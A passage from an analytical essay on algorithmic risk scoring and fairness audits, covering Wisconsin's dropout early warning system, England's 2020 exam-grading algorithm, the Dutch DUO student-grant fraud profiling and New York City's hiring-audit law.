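An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The study would have needed about twice as many students near the line for an estimate of 4.8 points to be clearly above zero.

The study may also understate the labels' effect in schools that followed the state's advice. The state let schools choose their own threshold, and a school that chose a different one might have treated students on either side of 78.5 alike. The comparison also can't measure the effect on a student who scored far below that cutoff, such as 30. As Liu and colleagues point out, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so a weak effect could mean that the help was poor or that students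 never got any.

Other evidence isn't much more encouraging. In 2014 the federal education department randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but did no better on suspensions or low grades.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. From a test group of about 40,000 students, they took the 11% whom each model ranked lowest. Of the students on the full model's list, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% on the school-level model's list.

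The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 100 students from either list produces about five extra graduates.

That assumes the help works equally well for everyone on both lists. If it benefits only students who would otherwise not graduate, as in the earlier formula for advising appointments, then using the full model's list would help about a fifth more students graduate for the same effort, because 39 of every 100 students on it would otherwise not graduate, compared with 32 of every 100 on the school-level list. The school-level list also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test group were not on it even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

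Still, the result supports the structural critics on one important point. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state can identify those schools without a risk score.

### Why Wisconsin stopped

By September 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, had also criticized the system (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*). About three weeks later the state removed the scores from school dashboards. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students. It told schools to use local data instead and did not mention race, false alarms or the 2021 analysis. In August 2026 the department's website still described the system's future as under evaluation.

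The state had known about the gap for two years, so the timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the audit. It is less clear whether students are better off. They no longer get misleading labels, but if the 5-point estimate is right, some borderline students have lost help that would have enabled them to graduate. The local data that replaced the scores could be just as biased, and nobody has published an audit of how schools use it.

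### England's 2020 grades

When the government in England cancelled exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual did an equality analysis before students saw their results and published the findings on results day.

The teachers were optimistic. On their grades alone, the share of A* grades at A level, the exams most English students take before university, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains how it used each school's past results to bring the grades down. For each subject and grade, the formula was in effect

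$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

Here $P$ is the share of this year's students at the school who will get the grade, and $C$ is the share who got it in recent years. $q$ is the share expected to get it among this year's students, given their previous exam results, and $p$ is the same figure for earlier students. $r$ is the share of students whose previous results are known.

Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students usually get an A*, this year's class is expected to do 3 percentage points better, and previous results are known for 80% of its students. The formula gives 12.4%, or about three students in a class of 25. The three whom the teacher ranked highest get an A*. The fourth-ranked student does not, even if she would have earned one in the exam, because her grade depends partly on how many A*s the school's students got in earlier years.

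The formula is unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, and used them alone for the smallest groups. This was statistically sensible, but students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' optimism. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points in German, where 70% of schools had very small groups, and by 0.8 points in mathematics, where 9% did. Small classes are also more common in independent schools, where the share of top grades rose by 4.7 points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

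Ofqual's equality analysis compared the gaps between groups of students with those of earlier years and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* reports that adjustments were similar in size across social groups. Relative to their teachers' grades, better-off students lost more at the top grades and poorer students lost more at lower grades.

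### Why publishing the analysis did not save the algorithm

Ofqual's 2020 algorithm lowered 39% of teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but students apply to university with several grades. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), 10% of candidates had calculated grades three or more grades below their teachers'. Since hardly any single grade fell that far, this figure must add up the drops across each student's subjects. An audit that counted each grade separately made the effect on students look smaller than it was.

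The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, an official review of the four UK nations' grading models, accepts that the gaps between groups did not widen, but gives several reasons why people lost confidence anyway. The regulators had not published the full method before results day, partly because they feared causing anxiety and influencing the grades teachers submitted. Few outside statisticians had been able to challenge the method. Staff had also done little to check individual results and relied on appeals to catch mistakes.

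The analysis also addressed a question that few students were asking, which was whether the gaps between groups were in line with those of earlier years. Because Ofqual used the earlier gaps as its standard, a process that reproduced an old disadvantage would pass. A student whose B had become a D could learn nothing about her own case from an average for her group, so the group statistics could not resolve the objection that fairness is owed to each person.

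After days of protest, the authorities in all four nations went back to the teachers' grades. In England, students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) describes. More than two-thirds of A-level candidates had at least one grade raised.

The final grades that replaced the calculated ones were not clearly fairer between groups. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* reproduces a later Ofqual finding that the calculated grades would have kept the relationship between students' backgrounds and results closer to that of earlier years than the final grades did. By Ofqual's chosen standard, the public rejected the better set of grades. People still dispute whether that standard was right. They also dispute how accurate either set was, because the exams that could have settled that question never took place.

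### Dutch checks on student grants

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays students who live away from home about €200 a month more than those who live with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple rule to choose whom to investigate for wrongly claiming the larger grant. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents. Investigators then decided whom to visit at home. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, visited almost 27,000 and accused nearly 10,000 of fraud.

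Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* notes that DUO did not record students' ethnicity, so it could not easily check whether the visits fell mainly on one group. In 2023, reporters asked 32 lawyers about their clients instead. Of 376 accused students, 97% had an ethnic minority background, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical, so the figure can't measure the disparity, but it led the education minister to halt the algorithm and commission an investigation from the accounting firm PwC. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC found the system had indirectly discriminated.

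Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, got better data from the national statistics office, which has records of where students' families come from and provided totals. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low. This suggests that both the formula and the investigators' own choices contributed to the disparity, so correcting only the formula would probably have left some of it in place.

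In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. Their program repeatedly splits students into clusters and looks for one whose members the system labels high-risk unusually often. They ran it on records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. The worst-affected cluster contained more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents. The national statistics confirmed that these traits were more common among students with a non-European migration background.

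The result is not very impressive, because the program mostly identified the rule's own inputs. Someone still had to suspect that those inputs were linked to migration. The rule had only three inputs, so a person who knew Dutch vocational colleges could have suspected the link by reading it. The difficulty was getting anyone at DUO to act on that suspicion. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers and a student had already told DUO of their suspicions, although the agency had claimed that it never received any such warning.

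The Dutch government's response went further than the official responses in Wisconsin or England. In 2024 the minister apologized on behalf of the government and announced a €61 million compensation plan. Under the scheme DutchNews.nl describes, about 12,000 students who had a home visit get €500 each, and 10,000 who lost money or faced other penalties get €2,000 each. Those payments come to about €26 million of an estimated €80 million total. Students who think they are owed more can submit evidence and ask for an individual settlement.

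Even so, €2,000 is only ten months' worth of the extra grant, and some students lived with an accusation of fraud for years. Under EU law, a rule with unequal effects can be legal if it is appropriate and necessary for achieving a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues found that DUO's rule lacked such a justification. They also cite the head of the Dutch data protection authority, who warned that similar rules are "around every corner" in government.

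### New York City's compulsory hiring audits

All three of these systems came under scrutiny because of a scandal or a one-off analysis. The best available test of requiring regular audits comes from hiring. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

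The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a version of statistical parity that divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. As a result, an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

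The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, probably because most applicants don't know that software ranked them.

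The comparison with education holds best for enforcement. If a law let colleges decide whether their own systems were covered and relied on students to complain, few colleges would probably publish audits either. A public register, like the one planned under the EU's AI Act, would at least let outsiders see who should have published one. The comparison is weaker for incentives, because employers who publish a bad ratio may be sued by rejected applicants, while a public college already reports a lot about its students and risks less by reporting more.

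The choice of measure would be a bigger problem in education than in hiring. The copy of the Ontario college's system would have an impact ratio of 0.83 for domestic and international students, which would pass because American regulators have traditionally treated only ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign. Domestic students would also appear to be the disadvantaged group, although the system more often missed struggling international students. New York's audits cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age, so a college that copied them would not discover that its system missed older students.

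### What students know and can contest

The two students who wrote for The Markup, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, first heard of Wisconsin's scores from a reporter in their third year of high school, when the state had already been scoring students for a decade. Both objected to the use of race and to the "high risk" label. Townsend wanted the state to use its statistics to improve schools in the areas it considered risky, similar to the school-level approach Perdomo and colleagues tested. Two students can't represent a whole state, but their account shows how little chance students had to challenge a label that only staff could see.

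Knowing about a decision isn't enough either. English students knew their grades within minutes, but they could not appeal directly and had to ask their school to do it on limited grounds. Hundreds of thousands of people received results on the same morning, and being able to compare them helped. Dutch students knew that inspectors had come to the door, but each saw only one visit. Reporters revealed the pattern by putting the lawyers' cases together.

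Students may also have different priorities from auditors. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of imagined systems that track attention or emotion in class, then asked them to rank six ethical concerns by comparing them in pairs. The students ranked autonomy and privacy highest, ahead of transparency, accuracy and fairness. They also preferred hints from the software to a visit from the teacher, partly because they didn't want to be singled out in front of their classmates.

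The students were reacting to camera-based monitoring they had only imagined, so their reactions may not apply to a risk score calculated from grades, though the embarrassment probably does. Most analyses of early warning systems treat a false alarm as a wasted appointment, which counts the advisor's lost time but not the effect on the student. A college could ask flagged students whether they knew why an advisor had contacted them and whether they were glad of it, since neither its error rates nor its complaints file includes this information.
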